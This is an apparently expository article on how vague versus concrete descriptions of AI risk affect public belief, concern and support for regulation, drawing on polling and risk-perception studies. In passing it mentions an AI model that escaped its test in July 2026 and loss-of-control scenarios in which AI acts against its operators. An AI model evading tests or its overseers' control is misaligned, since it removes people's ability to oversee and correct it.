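# Vague and concrete descriptions of AI risk, and their effect on support for regulation

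## What makes a description of AI risk vague or concrete

Some people warn the public that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity and give no further detail, while others tell the story of one child's experience with a chatbot. Campaigners, pollsters and academics have studied whether more detailed warnings make people believe in the danger more readily, worry about it more, support stricter rules or take action.

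Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, is at one end of the range. The best-known warning of this kind is a 22-word sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce such risks. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). It ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but gives no detail about how or when extinction would happen. Present harms are at the other end. These are harms that AI is already causing or that people widely report it to cause, such as bias, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), job loss or harm to children.

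For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. They describe the negative stories as either "existentially spectacular", with machines that outgrow human intelligence and take over, or "individually threatening", with a risk to someone's livelihood or safety. They recorded what the experts believed about the stories in circulation and did not count the stories themselves. The two kinds of story differ in how bad the harm is, how many people it affects, how soon it comes and how much detail the listener gets, so if a researcher finds one more persuasive, any of those differences could be the reason.

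### Frames

A frame is a way of describing an issue that stresses some features over others. Researchers distinguish two kinds, one of which, the equivalence frame, puts the same facts in different words. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) describes the standard example, a 1981 experiment in which participants chose between two treatments for people whose lives were at risk. One version gave the outcomes as lives saved, and the other gave the same outcomes as lives lost. Most people who read about lives lost chose the riskier treatment.

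*Equivalence and emphasis frames* distinguishes equivalence frames, which present logically equivalent information in different words, from emphasis frames, which pick out different aspects of the same issue. A speech about AI and jobs and a speech about AI and weapons use different emphasis frames, so their audiences hear different facts. When an equivalence frame changes people's answers in an experiment, the wording must be responsible because nothing else changed, whereas a change produced by an emphasis frame may be due to people learning something.

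Nearly all studies of AI risk messages use emphasis frames, which seem hard to avoid because making a threat more concrete usually means adding information. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is a rare study that comes close to testing an equivalence frame. The researchers took published articles about AI and prepared two versions of each, one with human-like wording (models that "think" and "make decisions") and one without. People read seven or eight pages of one version and answered questions before and after. The study measured 13 outcomes, including blame for AI harms, fear of losing control of AI and trust in safety testing. The human-like wording made no visible difference on 12 of them, and the result for the other was inconclusive. The two versions were not perfectly equivalent. In one passage, the human-like text said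 that recommendation systems influence what people buy, while the plain text said that companies use those systems to influence them, which gives readers someone to blame. Even so, the result suggests that word choice alone has little effect in a single sitting, and that any effect AI messages have comes mostly from their content.

### Four features, and severity as a separate matter

A vague description of AI risk names a danger but leaves most of the details open. A concrete description gives at least some of those details. Four are especially common in messages about AI: a stated mechanism, nearness in time, an identified victim and a precedent.

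An invented example shows how these features combine to make a description more concrete. "AI could disrupt hospitals" is vague. "Criminals could use AI to write software that locks a hospital's records" describes a mechanism. Adding "within the next year" makes the threat near in time. Saying that Maria, 54, would miss her heart operation adds an identified victim, and saying that the same thing happened at another hospital last spring adds a precedent.

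Each feature can be present without the others, and each comes in degrees. One of the texts that Hou and colleagues used warns that AI capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", which is near in time but gives no mechanism. Still, the features tend to occur together. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that an identified victim usually comes with vivid detail, near-certainty about the harm, and an event that has already taken place, so an experiment that adds a victim often adds a precedent too. The identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to respond more strongly to one particular person's suffering than to statistics, therefore has several possible causes.

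Severity is something else. By severity is meant how many people a harm affects and how permanently. Four one-line descriptions show that it varies independently of concreteness:

| | Vague | More concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Very severe | "AI could end humanity" | An AI-designed nerve agent used on a city |
| Less severe, or of unstated severity | "AI is bad for society" | A named teenager harmed by a chatbot |

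"AI could end humanity" differs from the teenager's story in severity, topic and the kind of remedy it brings to mind, as well as in concreteness. People constantly make this comparison in public arguments about AI messaging. Comparing descriptions within one row is better, but they can still differ in more than concreteness. Humanity would survive a nerve agent attack on a city, and such an attack involves people misusing AI, whereas many extinction warnings concern loss of control (AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop). The best test of concreteness would hold the outcome fixed, for example extinction through loss of control, and vary only how much the reader learns about how it would happen.

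### Why detail might help

The availability heuristic is one reason to expect concrete warnings to work better. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one study, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that start with K are easier to think of, and 105 of the 152 people picked the first position for most of the letters.

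Nobody can recall an example of extinction by AI. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems unique, people try to construct a story that leads to it from the present, and if they can't find a reasonable one, they treat the event as impossible or very unlikely. If so, stating a mechanism helps by giving readers such a story. A precedent gives them something to remember, but it may also limit what they imagine. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study of flood plains in which people seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the largest loss worth worrying about. A well-publicised AI incident could likewise make harm believable while limiting how much harm people can picture. Tversky and Kahneman were speculating about how people judge such events. Their ten experiments dealt with questions that have correct answers, about things like letters, word lists and committee sizes.

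The other reason is psychological distance, the sense of how far something is from oneself, here and now. Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, list four dimensions: time, space, social distance and how hypothetical the thing is. *Climate Change From a Distance* describes these more plainly as when an event happens, where, to whom, and whether it happens at all. Three of the features above fit this list quite well. Nearness in time reduces distance in time, an identified victim reduces social distance, and a precedent makes the event seem less hypothetical. Trope and Liberman hold that people think about distant things more abstractly and that this affects what they prefer and do. However, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested 11,775 people and found little support for the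 claim that people think about distant things more abstractly.

### Why it might not

"AI could end humanity" is hard to refute because it contains so little detail. A scenario with dates, companies and a sequence of events gives people more details to reject, any of which could be wrong. Such a scenario can never be more probable than the vaguer event it is an instance of, although people often judge it to be, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

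*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that "specificity made scenarios vivid, but also contestable." The researchers built and tested a program that helps people write a story about their own life after some future event, with a language model suggesting the next few words whenever they pause. The topics were science funding and satellite cybersecurity, so the results apply to AI risk only by analogy. In the science funding experiment, the story began with a 14-month wait for a medical specialist, presented as a result of cuts to training grants. When the researchers asked participants what had worked and what had not, the wait was the second most common answer to both questions. Some said it helped them imagine the consequences. Others found the wait unrealistic, or accepted it but did not believe that funding cuts had caused it.

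Concrete messages can still change people's policy views even if they draw complaints about plausibility. Such complaints were more common in the satellite experiment, where policy views also changed more.

Stories about individuals have a different weakness. A reader can believe the story and still regard the case as a fluke. One teenager's experience shows that a harm is possible, but gives almost no information about how often it occurs among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. A personal story can also draw attention away from policy. Among the participants in the science experiment who gave a substantive account of what had failed, about 13% said they got caught up in their own predicament and lost sight of science funding as a public question.

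### From belief to action

Whether a message "works" depends on what the researcher measures afterwards. There are five main outcomes, in rough order of how much they ask of a person:

1. Belief in the risk: whether people think the harm could happen, or how likely they think it is.
2. Concern: how much it worries them.
3. Policy support: the share of people, or the average rating, in favour of a stated rule when a survey asks.
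4. Salience: how important they think the issue is compared with other issues.
5. Action: whether they sign, donate, call a politician or change their vote.

Polls suggest that some people support AI regulation without first worrying about human extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of respondents concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, and 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. So at least 13% of respondents supported the standards without sharing the concern. They presumably had other reasons, and a message that raises fear of extinction would add nothing to their support.

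The gap between policy support and salience is wider. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and only 12% want less. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also advises on messaging, but its figure is in line with others. In a Harris survey for a Harvard research centre, reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of US voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Yet the people Navigator surveyed put AI behind inflation and the economy as a priority for the president and Congress. People can agree with a rule in a survey without giving anything up, so a politician deciding how to spend the next month may care more about the ranking.

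The clearest evidence that outcomes can come apart is from climate research. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, gave 59,440 people in 63 countries one of 11 short interventions or a neutral literary passage, and then measured four outcomes. A different intervention came top on each of the first three:

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Gain over the neutral passage |
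|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel psychologically closer | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share information online | Inducing negative emotions | 12.1 points |
| Effort on a tedious task that paid for tree planting | None | No gain |

All three winning interventions appeared to reduce tree planting, partly because they took longer and participants may have lost patience with the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the 11 interventions increased planting, but none of the three winners did. Measuring only willingness to share would have made frightening people look much more effective.

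In the two As-If Machine experiments, too, making a risk feel closer did not reliably shift policy attitudes. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who had co-written a personal story with people who had read an expert-written one on the same issue. The personal story made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). The effects on policy attitudes were 0.16 and 0.54. When the comparison group had instead co-written a story on an unrelated subject, the effect on science-funding attitudes was too small to distinguish from zero.

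Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that opinions on science funding were already more settled. The subject had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and people's ideology predicted their views on it better. That is plausible, but the two experiments also measured attitudes differently. The satellite study used seven items about importance, spending and voting, while the science study used only two. One of those two asked how much the respondent had benefited from American science, which is not really a policy question. If their explanation is right, a vivid story is less likely to change opinions on AI, because AI is in the news all the time.

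### Survey experiments and their precision

Most of the evidence on AI messages comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit participants, often through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assign them to read different texts. Everyone then answers the same questions, and the researchers compare the groups' average answers. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and prior opinions, apart from chance differences. Careful researchers also preregister the study, meaning that they publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so that they cannot pick the most flattering result later.

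Hou and colleagues included a before-and-after comparison without a second group, a weaker design, to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind. They gave 97 people a packet of articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, these readers rated AI's effect on society as worse, and the evidence for this shift was very strong. They also had less faith in safety testing, but this shift is less certain because the researchers asked different questions on that topic before and after, and gave everyone the two sets in the same order. Some of the apparent loss of faith could come from the second set of questions. Readers' views on who is to blame for AI harms barely changed, and the evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had shifted.

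The result of an experiment also depends on what the comparison group reads. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment with 1,654 people, parents read letters about climate change written in the voice of someone living in the future, some of them personalised to the reader. Compared with a factual climate report, neither kind of letter raised support for climate policies or willingness to donate. The experiment doesn't show whether the letters did better than no climate message. The 63-country study included a neutral passage to answer that kind of question.

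Then there is precision. Suppose 300 people read a vague warning, 300 read a concrete one, and about 70% of each group supports a proposed AI law, which is close to the figures in the American polls. Random variation alone will produce some difference between the groups. The 95% margin of error on that difference is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 300) ≈ 0.073,

or about 7 percentage points. If the concrete warning comes out 5 points ahead, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 12. The researchers would report no significant difference, and they might be missing a real effect that any campaign would be delighted with. If the true effect is a rise from 70% to 75%, an experiment of this size will detect it only a little more than one time in four. For a four-in-five chance, each group needs about 1,250 people.

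Experiments commonly use groups of 300 people. Ashkinaze and colleagues aimed for that number, which gave them a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question, that is roughly a rise in support from 70% to 80%. Rating scales carry more information than yes-or-no answers, so they make somewhat smaller effects detectable. But in the 63-country study, belief and policy support rose by between 2 and 3 points, and Vlasceanu and colleagues could measure those gains only because they had nearly 5,000 people per group.

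"No significant difference" can therefore mean either that the messages performed about equally or that the study was too small to tell. The width of the margin of error usually shows which. Hou and colleagues used another tool, the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit "some effect". It can provide evidence for no effect as well as against it.

Claims about subgroups need the most caution. Ashkinaze and colleagues found larger effects among people who knew little about science funding, but splitting 1,007 participants by familiarity and by task leaves only about 160 in each group. With groups that small, the margin on a yes-or-no question near 70% grows to 10 points. Findings that a message works on Republicans, parents or young people have the same problem unless the researchers recruited enough people from those groups.

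## What nuclear power, nanotechnology and climate change showed about describing risk

For decades, psychologists have measured how people react to alarming technologies. Nuclear power, nanotechnology and climate change are useful comparisons for AI because people began with different levels of knowledge and concern about each. Many already dreaded nuclear power, few had heard of nanotechnology, and climate change had been in the news for years before researchers tried new ways of describing it.

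### Dread and the unknown

Cars kill and injure far more people than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tried to explain such judgements. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, describe the procedure, which they later repeated. Participants estimated either the risk or the benefit of each item to society and said whether its current risk was acceptable. They then rated it on nine seven-point scales:

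- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well scientists understand it
- whether skill or care can prevent the harm
- whether the risk is new
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The answers were highly correlated, and factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many such ratings, reduced them to two. Dread risk combined mass deaths, near-certain fatality and a gut feeling of dread. Unknown risk combined newness, delayed effects, involuntary exposure and poor knowledge among scientists and the people exposed. In later papers, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), dread risk also included lack of control and unfairly distributed risks and benefits.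 When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 with about 80 Americans, dread had become more influential, but the ranking of the hazards had barely changed. Nuclear power had the second-highest risk rating of the 30 items, behind handguns and ahead of smoking and motor vehicles.

*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a 1980s review by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that the higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the more laypeople wanted its risks reduced and the stricter the rules they wanted. Experts' risk ratings mostly followed the number of deaths a year. Laypeople could estimate yearly deaths reasonably well when asked, so ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain why their ratings differed from the experts'. They seem to have meant something broader by "risk".

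Extinction by AI would presumably score near the top on most of these scales. It would kill everyone, nobody would have volunteered for it, individual skill would not protect anyone, and the scientists who warn of it say they do not fully understand the systems involved. The psychometric studies therefore imply that people who take the warning seriously will want strict rules even if they do not know how extinction would happen. Vagueness might even increase their support, because explaining the mechanism could make the danger less mysterious, though it could also make the danger easier to believe, as the availability heuristic suggests. When researchers split nuclear power into more specific hazards (reactor accidents, uranium mining and the transport of radioactive waste), they found much the same factors, with much the same relationship to perceived risk.

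However, these correlations compare hazards rather than people. Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 95 laypeople to see whether the pattern held between individuals judging the same hazard. Average perceived risk and average desire for risk reduction had a correlation of 0.81 across the 30 hazards, but the correlation between individuals averaged 0.43. The relationship between dread and perceived risk was weaker, with a correlation of at least 0.20 for only 13 of the 30 hazards. Six of the scales, including newness and voluntariness, had almost no relationship with perceived risk between individuals.

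Part of this drop is a measurement problem. Averaging cancels out careless answers, and if everyone gives nuclear power the top dread score, dread can't explain why some people consider it riskier than others do. A 1982 study recruited people with different views of nuclear power, including Sierra Club members and nuclear engineers, and found many of the expected links across 367 individuals. But the link between dreading a technology and wanting strict rules for it is still a correlation. It doesn't show that a message that increases someone's dread will make them want stricter rules.

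The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor caused no immediate deaths, and Slovic and colleagues expected few if any later deaths from cancer. Yet it led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and less use of reactors around the world. In their review, they suggest that people treated the accident as a signal that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it.

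To test this idea, they asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. Some, such as a bus skidding on ice, revealed little about future danger, while others revealed a lot, such as a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car model, since every car of that model would have the same fault. Ratings of suffering rose with the number of deaths. Worry, and the effort people wanted to put into preventing a repeat, rose with how much the accident revealed, and the number of deaths made no difference. In a second study, 78 students rated how strongly an accident with one or two deaths would serve as a warning for each of 30 hazards. Those ratings correlated at 0.92 with a combination of the dread and unknown scores.

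The samples were small and the accidents were hypothetical. But if the idea is right, an AI incident that hurts nobody could alarm people more than a deadly one, provided it suggests that developers can't control their systems. Researchers could check this by studying how people reacted to the model that escaped its test in July 2026.

### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States and its survivors. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million. The film depicted nuclear war very concretely, with a real Kansas town, ordinary characters and a firestorm sweeping across farmland. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over, and conservatives feared that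 it would.

The film *The Day After* doesn't seem to have changed public opinion on nuclear war. For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast on the same evening, and found no shift in views about weapons or nuclear war. Communications to the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups also showed no sign of a new movement. The one change was that people rallied behind President Reagan, although the film contradicted his administration's message that Americans could survive a nuclear war.

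One likely reason is that support for a freeze had little room to grow. Overpeck reports that as many as eight in ten Americans already backed one in polls by 1982, although as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour it. A film about the horrors of nuclear war gives people no reason to trust the Soviet Union. Timing may have mattered too. Powell's master's thesis cites survey data showing that expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were falling when the film appeared.

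The film also left the remedy open, so a viewer could be horrified by it and still support either a nuclear freeze or deterrence. Reagan's communications director complained that it showed how terrible nuclear war would be without addressing how to prevent one. Straight after the broadcast, Reagan's secretary of state told viewers that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that this was why the country kept a deterrent. A news programme interviewed a family that supported a freeze and a family that supported deterrence. Both thought the film opposed deterrence, and neither changed its opinion.

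Outcomes other than policy did change. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found a substantial effect on the salience of nuclear war and on people's emotions about it. People rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, fewer wanted to survive one, and they had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Even so, more people intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

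Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak suspect that the weeks of publicity contributed, which is plausible, but they had no comparison group that had missed the publicity too, so they could not rule out other events that month. People also do not always act on their intentions. Overpeck found reports of thousands of phone calls after the broadcast, candlelight vigils, and a few students who said months later that the film had made them want to vote. But the freeze movement was already active and organised much of this.

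The two studies measured different outcomes, so they don't conflict. The loss of faith in political action is the more worrying result for anyone who warns the public about extinction, because people who read a vivid description of catastrophe can come to believe there is nothing they can do.

### Nanotechnology and people's values

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, let researchers watch opinions form almost from scratch, whereas opinions about nuclear weapons were already decades old by 1983. For *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Braman, Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,862 Americans in December 2006, when about four in five had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

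Earlier polls had found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more. This gave its supporters reason for optimism, because if knowledge was the cause, informing the public should win it over. The new survey found the same pattern. Of the people who said they had heard some or a lot about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else.

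To test this, the researchers gave about 1,500 people only a short definition of nanotechnology. About 350 others got the definition plus a paragraph on the technology's benefits, such as stronger materials and better treatments for disease, and a paragraph on its risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale. The average was 2.66 without the extra information and 2.65 with it.

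That average combined shifts in opposite directions. The researchers had also measured people's values on two scales. One runs from individualism, the view that people and markets should be left alone, to communitarianism, a suspicion of unrestrained self-interest. The other runs from respect for hierarchy to egalitarianism. They expected readers with different values to diverge because of cultural cognition, people's tendency to fit their factual beliefs about a danger to their values.

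| Values | Definition only | With balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

Higher numbers mean a more favourable view of nanotechnology. Both individualist groups were more favourable with the information and both communitarian groups were less favourable, which suggests that individualism mattered more than hierarchy. Individualism may also explain the earlier polls. People who already knew about nanotechnology were also less worried than others about nuclear power, mad cow disease and private gun ownership, and reading about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. More likely, people with individualist values worry less about such risks and are more inclined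 to read about new technology.

The journal version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), describes its evidence as strong, which seems a little generous. The shifts are small for a four-point scale, and the 350 readers were divided among four types, with fewer than 90 in each on average. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. Republicans and Democrats did not move apart significantly. The experiment also doesn't compare vague with concrete warnings, since everyone in the second group read the same rather vague paragraph about risks.

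The finding is still useful for a technology that few people know. A message that leaves average opinion unchanged may still have pleased one group and annoyed another. A campaign that tests its message only on the public as a whole could miss this and help turn a technical question into a partisan one. Braman and colleagues thought such a split was avoidable, and expected that careful framing could help people with different values take the same facts from the same text.

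### Bringing climate change closer

Climate communicators had good reason to think that making the threat feel near would help. In a representative survey of the British public, Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (*The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, 2012) found that people who saw climate change as psychologically closer were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected serious effects in developing countries were also readier to act, so distant harm seemed to motivate people too. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, concern may have made climate change feel close instead of the other way round.

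Later evidence has been less encouraging. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed polls and experiments from many countries. It concluded that most people already think climate change is happening now and near them, and that attempts to make it feel closer have mostly failed to increase climate action. This fits the large experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues, in which making climate change feel closer raised belief in it only slightly.

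Other researchers varied the stated reason for acting on a threat rather than the description of the threat itself. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two survey experiments with 1,664 people in total. Some participants read the usual argument that climate policy reduces the risks of climate change. Others read that it would help the economy, strengthen communities or improve health. According to Vox (2016), the researchers measured willingness to support action in three ways, ranging from personal to policy action. None of the alternative arguments did consistently or significantly better than the usual one, even among climate sceptics.

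These experiments were too small to rule out gains of 2 or 3 points. If each one tested all four arguments on equal groups, only about 200 people read each argument. The results do count against the larger gains campaigners might hope for from a new slogan. Climate Home News contrasts them with a 2012 paper in which a focus on public health made people feel hopeful. But feeling hopeful about a policy is different from supporting it, as *The Day After* showed with fear.

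In *Narrative Risk Communication as a Lingua Franca for Environmental Hazard Preparation*, Raile, Shanahan and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to all 9,355 residential addresses they had identified along the Yellowstone River in Montana. Each questionnaire contained one of nine messages about flooding. Some messages described the homeowner as a hero who prepares, and others as a victim who suffers the damage. The hero language made people feel more positive, and the researchers' statistical model linked that feeling to stronger intentions to prepare. The researchers concluded that hero language worked better than language of fear or victimhood.

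Raile and colleagues were trying to get around the well-known problem that people who perceive a high risk often do no more about it than anyone else. Their solution, a message that casts the reader as the hero, may not carry over to AI because it needs something for the reader to do. A homeowner can buy insurance or move valuables upstairs, but nobody can prevent loss of control of an AI system from home.

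### What survives retelling

Most people hear about a warning from someone else, as those who didn't watch *The Day After* did. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause great public concern as they pass through society. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) tested part of this idea with a task similar to the game of telephone.

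The experiment had 154 participants in 14 chains, half on nuclear energy and half on food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles that together gave a balanced account of the topic, then wrote a message for the next person, who read it and wrote another, and so on through eight positions. At the sixth position each chain split into two branches, and on one of them the sixth person also received the original articles.

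The messages became more negative along the nuclear chains. Overall, 74% of the positive and negative statements in those chains were negative, compared with 65% in the food chains. The data don't establish Jagiello and Hills's conclusion that dreaded topics become negative faster. The increase in negativity along the chain was statistically significant for nuclear energy and not for food additives, but the difference between the two increases was not significant. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment had little chance of detecting such a difference. The topics also differ in more than dread, since the nuclear articles described the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, which gave people in those chains famous precedents to pass on.

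Reintroducing the original articles made the sixth person's message more accurate. 20% of statements were distorted, compared with 61% when the articles were not reintroduced. But the message was not significantly less negative, so people seem to have corrected the facts without changing the tone. People who already knew more about the topic passed on less negative messages and changed their own opinions less.

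The chains also give some idea of how much detail is lost. In the nuclear chains, a statement had a 37% chance of being dropped each time someone passed the message on. If every statement had the same chance each time, only about one in ten would survive five retellings. A long account of how an AI system might escape human control would probably reach most people as a sentence or two, and quite possibly as the kind of vague warning it was meant to improve on. A precedent may last better because it needs few words. One of the researchers' examples of a negative statement is "Remember Chernobyl?", which works because readers already know what happened there.

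### What to expect with AI

Support for regulating AI is already high, as support for the nuclear freeze was in 1983. A more concrete warning therefore has less room to raise support than to change how much people care, whether they intend to act and whether they think acting would help. Where opinions have settled, it is likely to shift policy support by a few points at most. A description that doesn't specify a remedy may strengthen support for whatever remedy people already favoured.

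AI could still turn out differently, partly because people's views of it may be less fixed than their views of climate change. Its place on the psychometric scales also depends on which kind of AI people have in mind. A chatbot that helps with homework is familiar and people choose to use it, while an AI system that escapes human control is new, involuntary and potentially fatal to everyone. When a survey asks about "the risks of AI", respondents can each decide which of these to think about, so a concrete description may change the answers by changing what people are judging.

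The familiar risks that people compare AI to could also matter. According to Slovic and colleagues, Johnson and Tversky suggested that people judge a new risk by its similarity to risks they already know. After someone poisoned packets of the painkiller Tylenol, people became afraid of other over-the-counter medicines, but not of foods that could have been poisoned just as easily. Johnson and Tversky also speculated that nuclear power suffered from its resemblance to nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's statement mentions pandemics and nuclear war alongside AI, while a story about a child and a chatbot is more likely to remind people of social media. People who compare AI to pandemics or nuclear war may want international controls, while those who compare it to social media may want age limits.

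## Warnings of extinction: one sentence in 2023, detailed scenarios in 2025

In a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023, the signatories called for the world to treat extinction by AI as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't describe how it might happen or what to do about it. In 2025, some of the people most worried about extinction published long stories in which it happens step by step.

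### What 22 words could and could not do

The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and a US congressman also signed. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 researchers, engineers and executives had signed by the day the statement was published. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed.

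Two months earlier another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a longer letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but few from the leading AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). The sentence he later signed had no technical nuance either, so the demand for a pause was probably the larger obstacle to his signing the letter.

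The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept the statement short. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that a longer text can bury the main point and that "people might object to small details". He also didn't want to push for 30 possible interventions. Experts who disagreed about the specific dangers, or about what to do, could sign because the sentence specified neither. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for people who had voiced such worries only in private. If the aim was to show how many experts were worried, the names mattered more than the content, and fewer experts would probably have signed a statement that said how AI could cause extinction.

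A reader therefore learned that famous people were worried but not why. Meyer suspected that executives liked the sentence partly because it lacked detail, which let it make their technology sound powerful without limiting what they can do. This is only partly convincing, because Altman was willing to make concrete proposals. He had asked the Senate for regulation that same month, supported licences for developers of the most advanced models, and joined two colleagues in proposing an international agency like the one for nuclear energy. But he had chosen these proposals himself, and they did not include a pause.

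### What the public made of it

Three days after the statement appeared, Rethink Priorities, a think tank with close ties to the effective altruism movement, began asking Americans about it. Many people in that movement consider AI one of the gravest risks. The think tank surveyed 2,407 adults on Prolific and used a statistical model to adjust their answers to the makeup of the US population. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

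Agreeing required nothing of respondents, and most of them were not very worried. An estimated 68% worried about the negative effects of AI "only a little bit" or less in their daily lives, compared with 71% in April. When Rethink Priorities asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, answers varied widely. The most common was around 1%, but the median was 15% and the mean 26%. In its April survey, which offered verbal categories instead of percentages, an estimated 66% chose "not at all likely". The public can hardly have become that much more alarmed in under two months while worrying about as little as before, so much of the difference probably comes from how the surveys asked the question.

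Two later polls used the statement's exact wording, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. Age may explain some of the gap, since Rethink Priorities had found the most disagreement among the youngest adults.

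In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers, then sorted the explanations of the 31.2% who disagreed. People could give more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
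| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Many people in the largest group objected to the comparison, the most concrete part of the sentence. One wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Others named a priority of their own, often climate change. Among people who disagreed, younger ones gave this kind of reason more often than older ones (43.3% versus 27.8%). Although the statement was short, it still ran into the problem Hendrycks wanted to avoid, because people objected to one of its few details.

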